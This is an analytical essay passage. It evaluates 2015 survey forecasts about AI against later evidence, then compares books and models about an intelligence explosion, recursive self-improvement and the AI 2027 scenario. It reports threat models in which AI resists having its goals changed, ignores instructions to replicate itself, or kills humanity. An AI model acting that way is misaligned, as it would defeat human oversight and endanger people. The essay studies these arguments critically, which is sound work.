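| First AI on a corporate board | 30.5% | 2026 | 2038 |
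| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 5.1% | 2025 | 2027 |
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 3.2% | 2021 | 2022 |
| Driverless cars are 10% of US cars | 1.0% | 2026 | 2026 |

Only the date for the board changes much. The published year is 2026 for both the board event and driverless cars, but nearly a third of respondents thought the board event would never happen, while almost nobody thought that about the cars.

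The report also gives the percentage of respondents who expected each event within ten years. These percentages are not probabilities, because the council asked each person for a single date range, whereas AI Impacts asked researchers for probabilities. If all 816 respondents had thought an event had a 60 percent chance of happening by 2025, all of them might have chosen a date by 2025, and the report would have shown 100 percent.

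The mean can also fall later than the date most people chose. If eight people in 2015 say 10 years and two say 15, the mean is 11 years, or 2026, although 80 percent expect the event by 2025. The answers on driverless cars followed this pattern, with a mean of 2026 and 78.2 percent of respondents expecting the event by 2025.

The report gives no response rate and few details about the respondents beyond their industry. People who build and sell a technology may know more than others about how it will develop, but they also have reasons to believe that customers will want it. The council did not survey a comparison group from outside the industry, so the effect of either factor on the answers is unknown.

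### Driverless cars

The forecast for driverless cars is the easiest of the four to check. The Federal Highway Administration counted 284.6 million registered motor vehicles in the United States in 2023. Of these, 96.9 million were automobiles, a category that leaves out trucks, buses and motorcycles. Ten percent of those automobiles is about 9.7 million.

Waymo, the largest American driverless-taxi company, recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025, according to the NTSB, the agency that investigates transport accidents. Some of the cars had stopped for school buses and then driven on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) confirms that Waymo owned all the affected vehicles. The recall may not have covered every Waymo car, and other companies had some driverless cars too. But reaching 10 percent would have taken about 3,200 times as many cars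 as Waymo recalled. Even if the true number of driverless cars was ten times larger than the recall, the forecast was too high by a factor of more than 300.

The average forecast date was 2026, so the end of 2025 is slightly early to judge it, but one more year makes little difference to a gap this large. Waymo's service is growing quickly. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) reports more than 14 million trips that year, over three times as many as in 2024. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* (2026) reports 500,000 paid rides a week. If the number of cars also doubled every year from 3,067, it would reach 9.7 million around mid-2037.

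Some of the error probably came from overlooking how slowly people replace their cars. Americans buy roughly 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, so 10 percent of all registered vehicles equals nearly two years of sales. The technology would have had to be ready, affordable and popular well before 2025. The LEAP experts' forecast for self-driving cars requires far fewer vehicles, because it covers only ride-hailing trips, and a fairly small fleet of busy taxis can carry a lot of passengers.

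A car that can steer itself is not driverless if a person has to watch the road, though a more generous reading would count it. Schwab mentions that Tesla made its recent cars "semi-autonomous" with a software update in October 2015.

### Corporate audits

The survey found that 75.4 percent of respondents expected AI to perform 30 percent of corporate audits by 2025. In June 2025, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, published its first guidance on AI in audits. The FRC (2025) described AI tools in its announcement as "becoming a reality in certain audit scenarios".

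The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), which accompanied the guidance, found that firms were increasingly using automated tools to assess risks and gather evidence. Not all such tools use AI. According to *FRC*, a report in Scottish Financial News, the six largest firms tracked how much their staff used the tools but did not formally measure their effect on audit quality.

Whether the forecast came true depends on what "performed by AI" means. If it includes any audit in which AI helped, the share may well have passed 30 percent, but the FRC's review does not count such audits. If it means that AI does the audit in place of people, the British evidence strongly suggests that the forecast did not come true. Guidance from 2026 gives examples of AI use such as summarising board minutes and reviewing contracts, and ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* stresses that firms and individual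 auditors remain accountable for the results.

The survey report supports the stricter reading, since it lists the event under "AI and White-Collar Jobs" and describes how AI could replace work that people do. British evidence cannot settle the question for the whole world, but it would be surprising if AI had taken over 30 percent of audits worldwide while a major regulator was still describing AI tools as new.

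### A vote on the board

Respondents were least confident about an AI on a corporate board, which 45.2 percent expected by 2025. In October 2025, Kazakhstan's state investment fund, Samruk-Kazyna, said it had appointed one. Its *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI, a system based on a Kazakh language model, as an independent board member with voting rights. SKAI could draw on the board's decisions since 2008, and Euronews (2025) reported that it would vote on strategy, finance and governance. Two weeks later, SKAI took part in its first board meeting, which the prime minister chaired, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025).

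The Kazakhstan Stock Exchange's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025), published a few days before SKAI's introduction, listed the fund's directors and put the board at "six persons" after one director's removal. The notice came too early to show whether the fund later added SKAI to its legal list of directors. In its annual report for 2025, Samruk-Kazyna describes SKAI as a set of AI assistants for areas such as procurement, finance and human resources. The news agency Fergana asked whether the appointment was simply a publicity stunt.

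The forecast came true about three months before its deadline if a director needs only a title and a vote. But SKAI's title and vote don't show that it qualifies if a director must be someone shareholders can hold responsible for a bad decision.

Schwab's own appendix also includes an earlier candidate for the first AI on a corporate board. It reports that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment fund, had already appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board. The BBC covered the appointment in 2014, the year before the survey. On the same page, Schwab repeats that 45 percent of respondents expected the first AI on a corporate board by 2025. The event had already happened when the respondents forecast it, unless VITAL did not count, in which case the appendix should have explained why.

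### Events that nobody can check

Of the four AI events, respondents were most confident about the first robotic pharmacist in the United States. On average they expected it in 2021, and 86.5 percent expected it by 2025. But the report never defines a robotic pharmacist, and its example of robots at work is Baxter, a factory machine that sorts parts.

The forecast of a robotic pharmacist cannot be judged fairly because the survey did not establish what respondents meant by the term. They may have meant a machine that picks and packs pills, and the University of California, San Francisco announced in 2011 that its hospital pharmacy had such robots. But they may have meant one that also checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations and advises patients, which would be much harder to build.

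Several events unrelated to AI have the same problem. One is the first city with more than 50,000 people and no traffic lights. Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, already fitted that description in 2015 because police officers direct its traffic. The council presumably meant a city where connected cars had made traffic lights unnecessary, but it did not specify this. The smartphone event refers to 90 percent of "the population", which would include babies, while the report's discussion uses figures for adults in individual countries.

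The blockchain event, in which 10 percent of world economic output is stored on blockchains, is also poorly defined, because output is a flow of goods and services over a year and cannot be stored. The report compares it with the total value of all bitcoin, which it puts at 0.025 percent of world output in 2015. Reaching 10 percent by 2025, as 57.9 percent of respondents expected, would have required that ratio to increase 400-fold, or about 82 percent a year for ten years.

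| AI event | Expected by 2025 | Position at the end of 2025 | Source for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 86.5% | Undecidable, because the report does not define it | World Economic Forum |
| Driverless cars are 10% of US cars | 78.2% | False by a factor in the hundreds or thousands | FHWA, NTSB |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75.4% | Probably false if AI must replace auditors | FRC |
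| First AI on a corporate board | 45.2% | True if a title and a vote are enough | Samruk-Kazyna |

The event that respondents doubted most therefore has the strongest case for having happened. A single organisation could make it happen by holding a meeting, and had a reason to, because being first attracts publicity. No single organisation could put millions of driverless cars on American roads. The council averaged the answers to both kinds of question in the same way, although a first instance depends on the most eager organisation in the world and a market share depends on ordinary buyers.

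### The missing chatbots

Three of the 21 events involve 3D printing and two involve blockchains, but none involves software that can hold a conversation, write an essay or produce code on request. By the end of 2025, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT were far more common than driverless cars. Chatbots fit the report's definition of a shift that hits mainstream society better than most of the events it lists.

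Schwab comes closer in the main text. He discusses programs that write news stories and cites a New York Times quiz in which readers struggled to tell a human writer from a machine. He also quotes a forecast by Kristian Hammond, co-founder of Narrative Science, that algorithms could generate 90 percent of news by the mid-2020s. Hammond was thinking of automated journalism, though, not of one program that could do many kinds of work. Schwab's endnotes also cite the announcement of OpenAI's founding in December 2015, a month before his book came out.

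Schwab also added two undated events of his own to the appendix: the birth of the first person with a deliberately edited genome, and the first person with a fully artificial memory implanted in the brain. In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins with edited genomes.

The survey could not have corrected the council's omissions, because respondents only estimated when events drawn from the council's own discussions would happen. If respondents had named events themselves, they might have suggested something closer to a chatbot. But the council would then have had hundreds of differently worded answers, which are much harder to average.

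### A snapshot of expectations

The fairest defence of the survey is that the council never promised its forecasts would be right. In its report, the council called the survey "a snapshot of expectations" and acknowledged that the speed of change is hard to predict. The survey can accurately record what 816 people expected even if all of them were wrong. A council member wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *Deep Shift* (2015) that the aim was to make people aware of changes they were unprepared for. The council also published the share of "never" answers for every event and explained why it excluded them from the averages.

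The Forum's publicity was less careful. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in the Boardroom and Other Technology Tipping Points* (2015), a press release from the day of publication, states that the survey "predicts dates" when technologies will become mainstream. The release also contradicts itself about the robotic pharmacist, which it first lists among the events that more than 80 percent of respondents expected by 2025 and later puts at 75 percent. *Survey*, from the news site Quartz, uses the results to describe the reader's life in ten years' time, taking a call on an implanted iPhone while a self-driving car heads for a robot-run pharmacy.

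Schwab went further than the report too, writing that all 21 events were "expected to occur in the next 10 years". Yet the average dates for four of them were 2026 or 2027, and fewer than half of the respondents expected an AI on a corporate board by 2025. In his appendix, Schwab promises the dates when the technologies should reach the market, but he gives only the percentages for 2025, leaving out the average years and the "never" answers. An endnote cites the two pages of the original report that explain the method, and those pages also show that 30.5 percent of respondents thought no AI would ever sit on a company's board.

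## Books that argue AI will pass a point of no return

Five popular books on AI describe a change that people could no longer stop after some threshold: James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) and *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* (2023), and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Most of them treat the date as a side issue. Klaus Schwab's book, by contrast, dates most of its tipping points but gives no reason why any of the changes would continue by itself.

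### Explosions, a wave, and before and after

Bostrom and Barrat both build on a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". He said such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, and Barrat took the title of his first book from that idea.

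Bostrom, a philosopher, expresses the argument as a ratio, in which the speed at which an AI system improves equals the skilled effort going into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. At first, people supply the effort. Bostrom's threshold, the "crossover", comes when the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do. From then on, each improvement adds to the effort going into the next one.

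Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, became interested in AI after interviewing Kurzweil in 2000, but came to much darker conclusions. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a review essay on Barrat, Bostrom and Kurzweil, Berke finds that all three describe a similar threshold, at which a human-level AI with plenty of computing power would quickly turn itself into a superintelligence. Barrat imagines descendants of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, that ignore instructions to improve human lives and instead build more and better copies of themselves. His second book applies the warning to chatbots and other recent systems.

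Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divide history into "before" and "after". Before the threshold, an AI is too weak to kill everyone, so its makers can correct their mistakes. Afterwards it is strong enough, and they must already have given it the right goals. The threshold requires only that AI keeps improving past human level, by whatever means. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote separately from the book, cites the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to the best ones. Go is a favourable example, though, because a program can play millions of games against itself and every game has a clear winner.

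Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, worries more about a technology spreading until nobody can contain it than about any one machine. He describes a commercial feedback loop in which demand pays for development, development lowers costs, and lower costs bring in more users and competitors. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find his reasoning unclear. In some passages he treats exponential growth as simply a property of technology, and in others he explains it by costs, demand and the incentives of company executives.

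| Author | Date | Way back after the threshold | Main image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | human-level AI by mid-century or sooner, superintelligence perhaps soon after | none, if a hostile superintelligence gains the upper hand | explosion |
| Barrat | none needed, because even a small chance of extinction is urgent | unlikely, because the AI would resist control | explosion |
| Suleyman | soon, with no single year | very difficult, but governments must try | wave |
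| Yudkowsky and Soares | unknown; their essay suggests probably within two decades | none | before and after |

None of the five books uses "tipping point" as its title or main image, but an explosion is close to the strict sense of the phrase. A flammable gas does not burn until something ignites it, and then the heat from each part ignites the next. Suleyman's image of a wave has no such threshold. The process he describes could be just as hard to stop, but he doesn't say at what level of cost or use it would begin to run by itself.

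An intelligence explosion also need not be irreversible. If a superintelligence ran on a few thousand machines and let people switch it off, they could still undo the change. Bostrom, Barrat, and Yudkowsky and Soares must therefore also argue that an AI with the wrong goals would prevent anyone from changing those goals. Suleyman must instead argue that too many people would own the technology for any government to recall it. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research supports neither argument.

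### What would make AI a tipping point

A short equation captures the feedback in Good's argument. Let A stand for the ability of AI systems, starting at 1, and suppose that the speed of improvement depends on ability itself:

dA/dt = A^p

The exponent p measures how strongly the speed of improvement depends on ability. Whenever ability doubles, the speed rises by a factor of 2^p. If p is 0.5, that factor is about 1.4, and the next doubling takes longer because ability has to increase by twice as much. If p is 1, the speed also doubles and every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If p is 2, the speed quadruples and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

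| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for ability to go from 1 to 2 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| From 2 to 4 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| From 4 to 8 | 1.66 | 0.69 | 0.125 |
| Ability at time 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |

When p is 2, the doubling times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so ability becomes infinite at time 1. For any p above 1, it becomes infinite at time 1/(p − 1). Real ability can't become infinite, so some limit that the equation leaves out, such as the supply of chips, would have to slow its growth first. The curves are hard to tell apart early on. At time 0.5, ability is about 1.6 for the two lower values of p and 2 for the highest.

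A fixed p doesn't produce a tipping point, even if it is 2. In that case, starting at 1.01 instead of 1 makes ability become infinite at time 0.99 instead of time 1, so a small push has only a small effect. AI would have a tipping point in the strict sense if p rose with ability, and the threshold would be the level of ability at which p passes 1. While people do most of the research, p may be well below 1, and progress depends on companies hiring more researchers and buying more chips. If AI then took over enough of the work to push p above 1, progress would speed up even with the same number of researchers and chips.

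Bostrom's crossover could come long before p reaches 1. AI might do 90 percent of the work of improving AI, but p could still be below 1 if each discovery made the next one much harder.

### What p consists of

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out what determines p. It measures progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when engineers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. In the paper's basic model, p is the sum of two effects. One is the effect of past discoveries on the difficulty of new ones. The other is the loop that the books describe, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which finds better algorithms.

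Past discoveries alone don't raise p to 1. Economists have found their effect to be well below that in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress has required ever more research. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years. The AI loop has to make up the difference, so Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Even fully automated research would slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

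The loop weakens wherever research depends on something AI can't supply. Human judgement about which ideas are worth trying may be one such input, and good training data may be another. Computing power for experiments is a third, and companies already use a great deal of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and the rest into final training runs.

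AI may also help with only part of the job. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's computing needs to zero, training still needs half as much computing power as before, so efficiency can double but then stops rising. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which p goes above 1 for a while and then falls back. A spurt could still be large and disruptive, but anyone who extrapolated from the middle of it would greatly overestimate later progress.

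### Has p passed 1?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether AI progress is self-sustaining. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and calculated that progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes both, reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of 9 percent a point, which would be below the 15 percent threshold.

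Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure, which is self-reported, is very likely too high. They also think the gain per point has been rising. If so, an average over many models understates the gain from the latest point. Their estimate is evidence that p was below 1 over that period as a whole, but weaker evidence about p in the most recent months.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Patel cites for a doubled pace of progress, appeared seven weeks later. The doubling is less certain than it sounds. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR's researchers analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. The researchers tentatively attribute about 80 percent of the current acceleration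 to AI.

Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind that 80 percent because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, though the companies give it access and free use of their models.

Even a well-established doubling in the pace of progress would not show that p is above 1. Suppose companies keep adding people and chips at the old rate, and every 1 percent of extra ability leads, through better research, to a further 0.5 percent. That 0.5 percent leads to another 0.25 percent, and so on. The total approaches 2 percent, so progress settles at twice its old pace. It would keep accelerating by itself only if each 1 percent led to more than another 1 percent. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply about 0.6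 percent, which would eventually give two and a half times the old pace. METR's finding is therefore what one would expect from a feedback loop that is strong but not yet self-sustaining.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, draws a more alarming conclusion. She reasons that ability depends on chips as well as algorithms, so if overall progress is twice as fast, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Experiments also need chips, so if chips and researchers matter equally, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. They also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about 12 times. If each new model increases the speedup further, the simplest extrapolation leads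 to superintelligence within a year.

A 12-fold speedup over the same 16 index points would be a gain of 17 percent per point, just above the threshold. But the internal models behind that figure are newer and probably score higher than Opus 4.8. If the speedup is spread over 20 points, the gain is 13 percent per point, just below the threshold. A few index points and some engineers' impressions are therefore enough to change the answer.

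In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. That would be important evidence, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz also concedes that someone looking only at publicly released models could see a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. Including the unreleased models makes the acceleration look sustained.

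Anthropic sets its own threshold at the point when AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks the company has already passed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had passed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. These thresholds are benchmarks for deciding on precautions. A company could double its pace and then stay at the new speed for years.

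### What AI researchers thought of the argument

AI Impacts put a version of Good's argument to researchers in its 2022 and 2023 surveys. It asked them how likely it was that, if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer in both years was "about even chance", an option that covered 41 to 60 percent.

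This was the middle of five options, which people without a firm opinion tend to choose. The answer is also conditional. A researcher who thought AI would never do most research could still accept the argument, so "about even chance" is not a forecast that an intelligence explosion will happen. A tenfold speedup also doesn't require p to be above 1. A loop in which each 1 percent of progress led to a further 0.9 percent would eventually produce the same speedup and then level off.

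In 2025, METR asked a small group of experts and superforecasters about a more modest acceleration, in which effective computing power, a measure that combines chips and better algorithms, would grow three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. By late 2026, Anthropic may have been more than halfway to that tripling.

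Specialists remain divided. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automated AI research, describes some observers who expect full automation and rapid acceleration, and others who see only a mundane extension of existing tools.

### Is this expertise or a view of history?

Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, doubt that technical knowledge can settle whether AGI will change society. They call writers who expect this change "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists, including Kurzweil and Suleyman, think it is inevitable, while weak ones, including Bostrom, think it is likely. Fisher and Severini argue that both views depend on questions that no computer scientist is specially qualified to answer: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether innovation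 speeds up, holds steady or stalls over the long run.

The idea of runaway progress is much older than AI. Fisher and Severini trace it to the historian Henry Adams, who predicted in 1909, based on the doubling of coal extraction, that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. They say Suleyman makes the same kind of claim about technology in general, with the authority of someone who builds AI.

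Bostrom is harder to criticize because he rejects Kurzweil's way of arguing from long-run trends and takes his dates from expert surveys, including the one he ran with Vincent Müller. Fisher and Severini reply that the surveys still depend on those trends, but less visibly, so readers take the median year for a scientific finding. They object to the Müller and Bostrom survey's low response rate and its reliance on people from the pair's own conferences. They also think that many AI researchers of the time had absorbed the same ideas about accelerating progress.

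The groups least enthusiastic about AGI also gave median years around mid-century, as did the much larger 2023 survey, so the complaint about the sample is weaker than it looks. But a better sample wouldn't resolve the objection that the whole field shares an assumption picked up from the same exponential charts.

The best reply is that a threshold argument doesn't need a theory of history. Kurzweil's argument depends on the price of computing continuing to fall as it has for decades. Bostrom's depends only on AI reaching the point where p exceeds 1, which slower progress would delay but not prevent. Fisher and Severini themselves describe three possible worlds, in which obstacles grow faster than innovations, at the same rate, or more slowly. These correspond to p below 1, equal to 1 and above 1. They regard the choice among these worlds as a matter of belief that can't be proved scientifically.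 Cunningham and colleagues treat the question as one of estimating p, and list the data that AI companies would have to publish for others to do so. The estimates are still poor, but engineers' productivity and the cost of training a model can be measured in ordinary ways.

This reply defends the mechanism better than the dates, and it does little to defend Suleyman, whose case does depend on a general pattern in the history of technology. Fisher and Severini acknowledge that sceptics also rely on such patterns. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72 percent. US internet use has since passed 90 percent. Fisher and Severini do not claim to have refuted the transformationalists, and they accept that the weaker version of the case may be defensible.

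These books also describe a feedback loop driven by people's beliefs rather than by algorithms. Companies and governments that believe AGI is inevitable will race to build it first, and the race makes AGI more likely, much as expecting a neighbourhood to tip made tipping more likely in Schelling's work. A popular book that persuades enough powerful people could contribute to the outcome it predicts, even if it was written as a warning.

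### If institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree with the books that AI will transform society, and they expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. Unlike the books, they think the speed of the transformation depends mainly on people and organisations, which change more slowly than AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that even electricity and the internet were "normal" technologies in this sense.

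Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may find promising drugs very quickly, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. They ask whether trials could be made faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations, since otherwise the benefits will arrive late.

Business surveys so far show little sign of the sudden change these books predict. In one survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten of the more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. Such a small gain is hard to reconcile with the books, although executives may be no better than anyone else at predicting a sudden change.

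The argument works well against Suleyman on speed. A technology can be cheap and available everywhere while hospitals, courts and factories take decades to reorganise around it. But Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is close to what worries Suleyman. They conclude that society should prepare to withstand misuse, because preventing the spread of AI won't be enough.

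The argument has much less force against Bostrom, Barrat, and Yudkowsky and Soares. An intelligence explosion would take place inside a few AI companies, so very few organisations would have to change. A new drug needs a regulator's approval before it can help anyone, but an AI could cause harm without approval. Kapoor and colleagues recognise that believers in superintelligence consider such obstacles irrelevant because they expect it to be powerful enough to overcome them. Slow institutions would restrain an AI that needed their cooperation, so the dispute is about how much a superintelligence could do without it.

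Kapoor and colleagues' second argument does bear on the explosion itself. They see a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and tasks whose results are easy to check, and most tests of AI's research ability use the latter. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. METR's doubled pace also concerns well-defined tasks. If AI can optimise a program but can't tell which research questions are worth asking, human judgement remains a bottleneck and holds p down.

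Cunningham and colleagues allow for this split. In one version of their model, AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms while its usefulness in the wider economy grows at an ordinary rate. They wrote in September 2026 that such an acceleration might solve long-standing puzzles in mathematics while messier fields lagged behind. Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis two months later. This fits their prediction, since a proof is about as easy to check as any result can be. Cunningham and colleagues add that the gap could close suddenly if a system built only to improve benchmark scores happened to discover a much better way of learning.

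Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but thinks their best arguments show only that the change will be slower and more uneven than believers expect, and do not challenge its direction. That is a large concession for a book about a point of no return, because if AI takes thirty years to go from human level to something far beyond it, people will have many chances to notice mistakes, change the rules or stop. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a slow approach still ends at a threshold, and that nobody knows where it is.

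People can also slow the process from outside. According to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition got at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Voters and planning boards have some control over when p passes 1 if that requires a growing supply of chips, but an intelligence explosion may need only the data centres already in operation if better algorithms are enough by themselves.

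## AI 2027, a scenario with dates

Most books about an intelligence explosion give no date for it. *AI 2027*, an online scenario published on April 3, 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, sets one in 2027 and describes how it would happen through the story of a fictional American company called OpenBrain.

Eli Lifland, a co-author, summarised the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's software research 1.5 times as fast. A year later, AI is close to doing all of the company's coding, and China steals a copy of it. During 2027, AI that improves AI becomes superintelligent. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing China, and AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, the company slows down a little and ends up with AI that shares human goals.

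AI 2027 was meant to be accurate as well as readable. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them engaging. But a story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contains 20 independent claims, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 12 percent. It is fairer to judge the scenario by how fast the world is moving along its path than by whether every event happened.

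### From 15-minute tasks to superintelligence

The supporting calculations start with the length of the tasks that AI can do. METR measures this as a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need to do the tasks that the model completes with a given reliability. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80 percent success rate on tasks that take people 15 minutes.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated in *Timelines Forecast* when the horizon would be long enough for a "superhuman coder". They defined this as AI that does a company's coding 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for every engineer it employs, using 5 percent of its computing power. Lifland thought this required a horizon of ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough.

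Both expected the horizon to double about every 4.5 months at first. They gave roughly even odds to a constant doubling time and to one that shrinks by 10 percent with each doubling. In the second case, n doublings take

T = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Date if doubling time is constant | Date if it keeps shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | late 2028 | summer 2027 |
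| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | spring 2031 | spring 2028 |

These dates assume 2,000 working hours a year and leave out several adjustments, including one for AI's help with AI research. With the adjustments, both men got a median of 2027 from this method.

A second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which the trend in AI scores reached the level of the best people in 2026. It then adds time for the things that make real work harder, such as large codebases and vague instructions. Lifland's estimates of this extra time add up to about 42 months at the 2024 rate of progress. His median from this method was 2028, while professional forecasters at FutureSearch used it and got 2032.

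Superhuman coders would then speed up AI research, although the company would have no more chips for experiments than before. In a post archived as *AI 2027*, Alexander explains that the team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but the same computing power. Most said somewhat faster. The team calculated that these gains would compound and lead to superintelligence in about a year.

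The story's year was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the authors began writing in 2024. At the time, he felt that AI mainly lacked the ability to carry out long tasks. Lifland told AXRP that the models of timelines and takeoff came late in the project and mostly explained what the authors already thought. The models therefore did not set the year, and they are weak evidence for it.

### The story's year and the authors' medians

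By the time the scenario came out, none of the main forecasts behind it had a median of 2027. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped to 2028 and that other members of the team had later dates. After allowing for factors outside the models, the median for a superhuman coder was 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely single year and because rewriting the story would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four in five possible futures.

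The most likely year often comes before the median, because AI can arrive decades after the most likely year but only a few years before it. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10 percent chance before 2027, 16 percent in 2027, 13 percent in 2028, 11 percent in 2029 and less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the event has only a 26 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

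News coverage missed this distinction when the authors released a new model at the end of December 2025. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described them as backpedaling from a prediction that this would probably happen by 2027. The early 2030s matched Lifland's new median, but 2027 was the year of a story built around Kokotajlo's old median. Each man had moved his own date by roughly two years.

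Kokotajlo had already written on X that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", and the Irish Examiner quoted the post. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) corrected the coverage on January 27 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the team made Kokotajlo's numbers the default on its website to reduce the confusion. The team was partly to blame, because it had put the year in the title and had added the note about most likely years and medians to the scenario's front page only in November 2025.

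The title of their next scenario, *AI 2040*, is even easier to misread. Published in July 2026, it describes what Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) think governments should do. In the story, the United States and China delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### A bug worth nine months

In June 2025, titotal, who later criticised the LEAP survey's "23 percent" question, published a long critique of the scenario's timelines model. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

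titotal had found a mistake in the code. The model assumed that AI's boost to research would grow gradually until the superhuman coder arrived. If AI makes research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the boost halfway through should be 1.87. The code gave 3.06, so research sped up too early. Fixing this pushed the median back by nine months.

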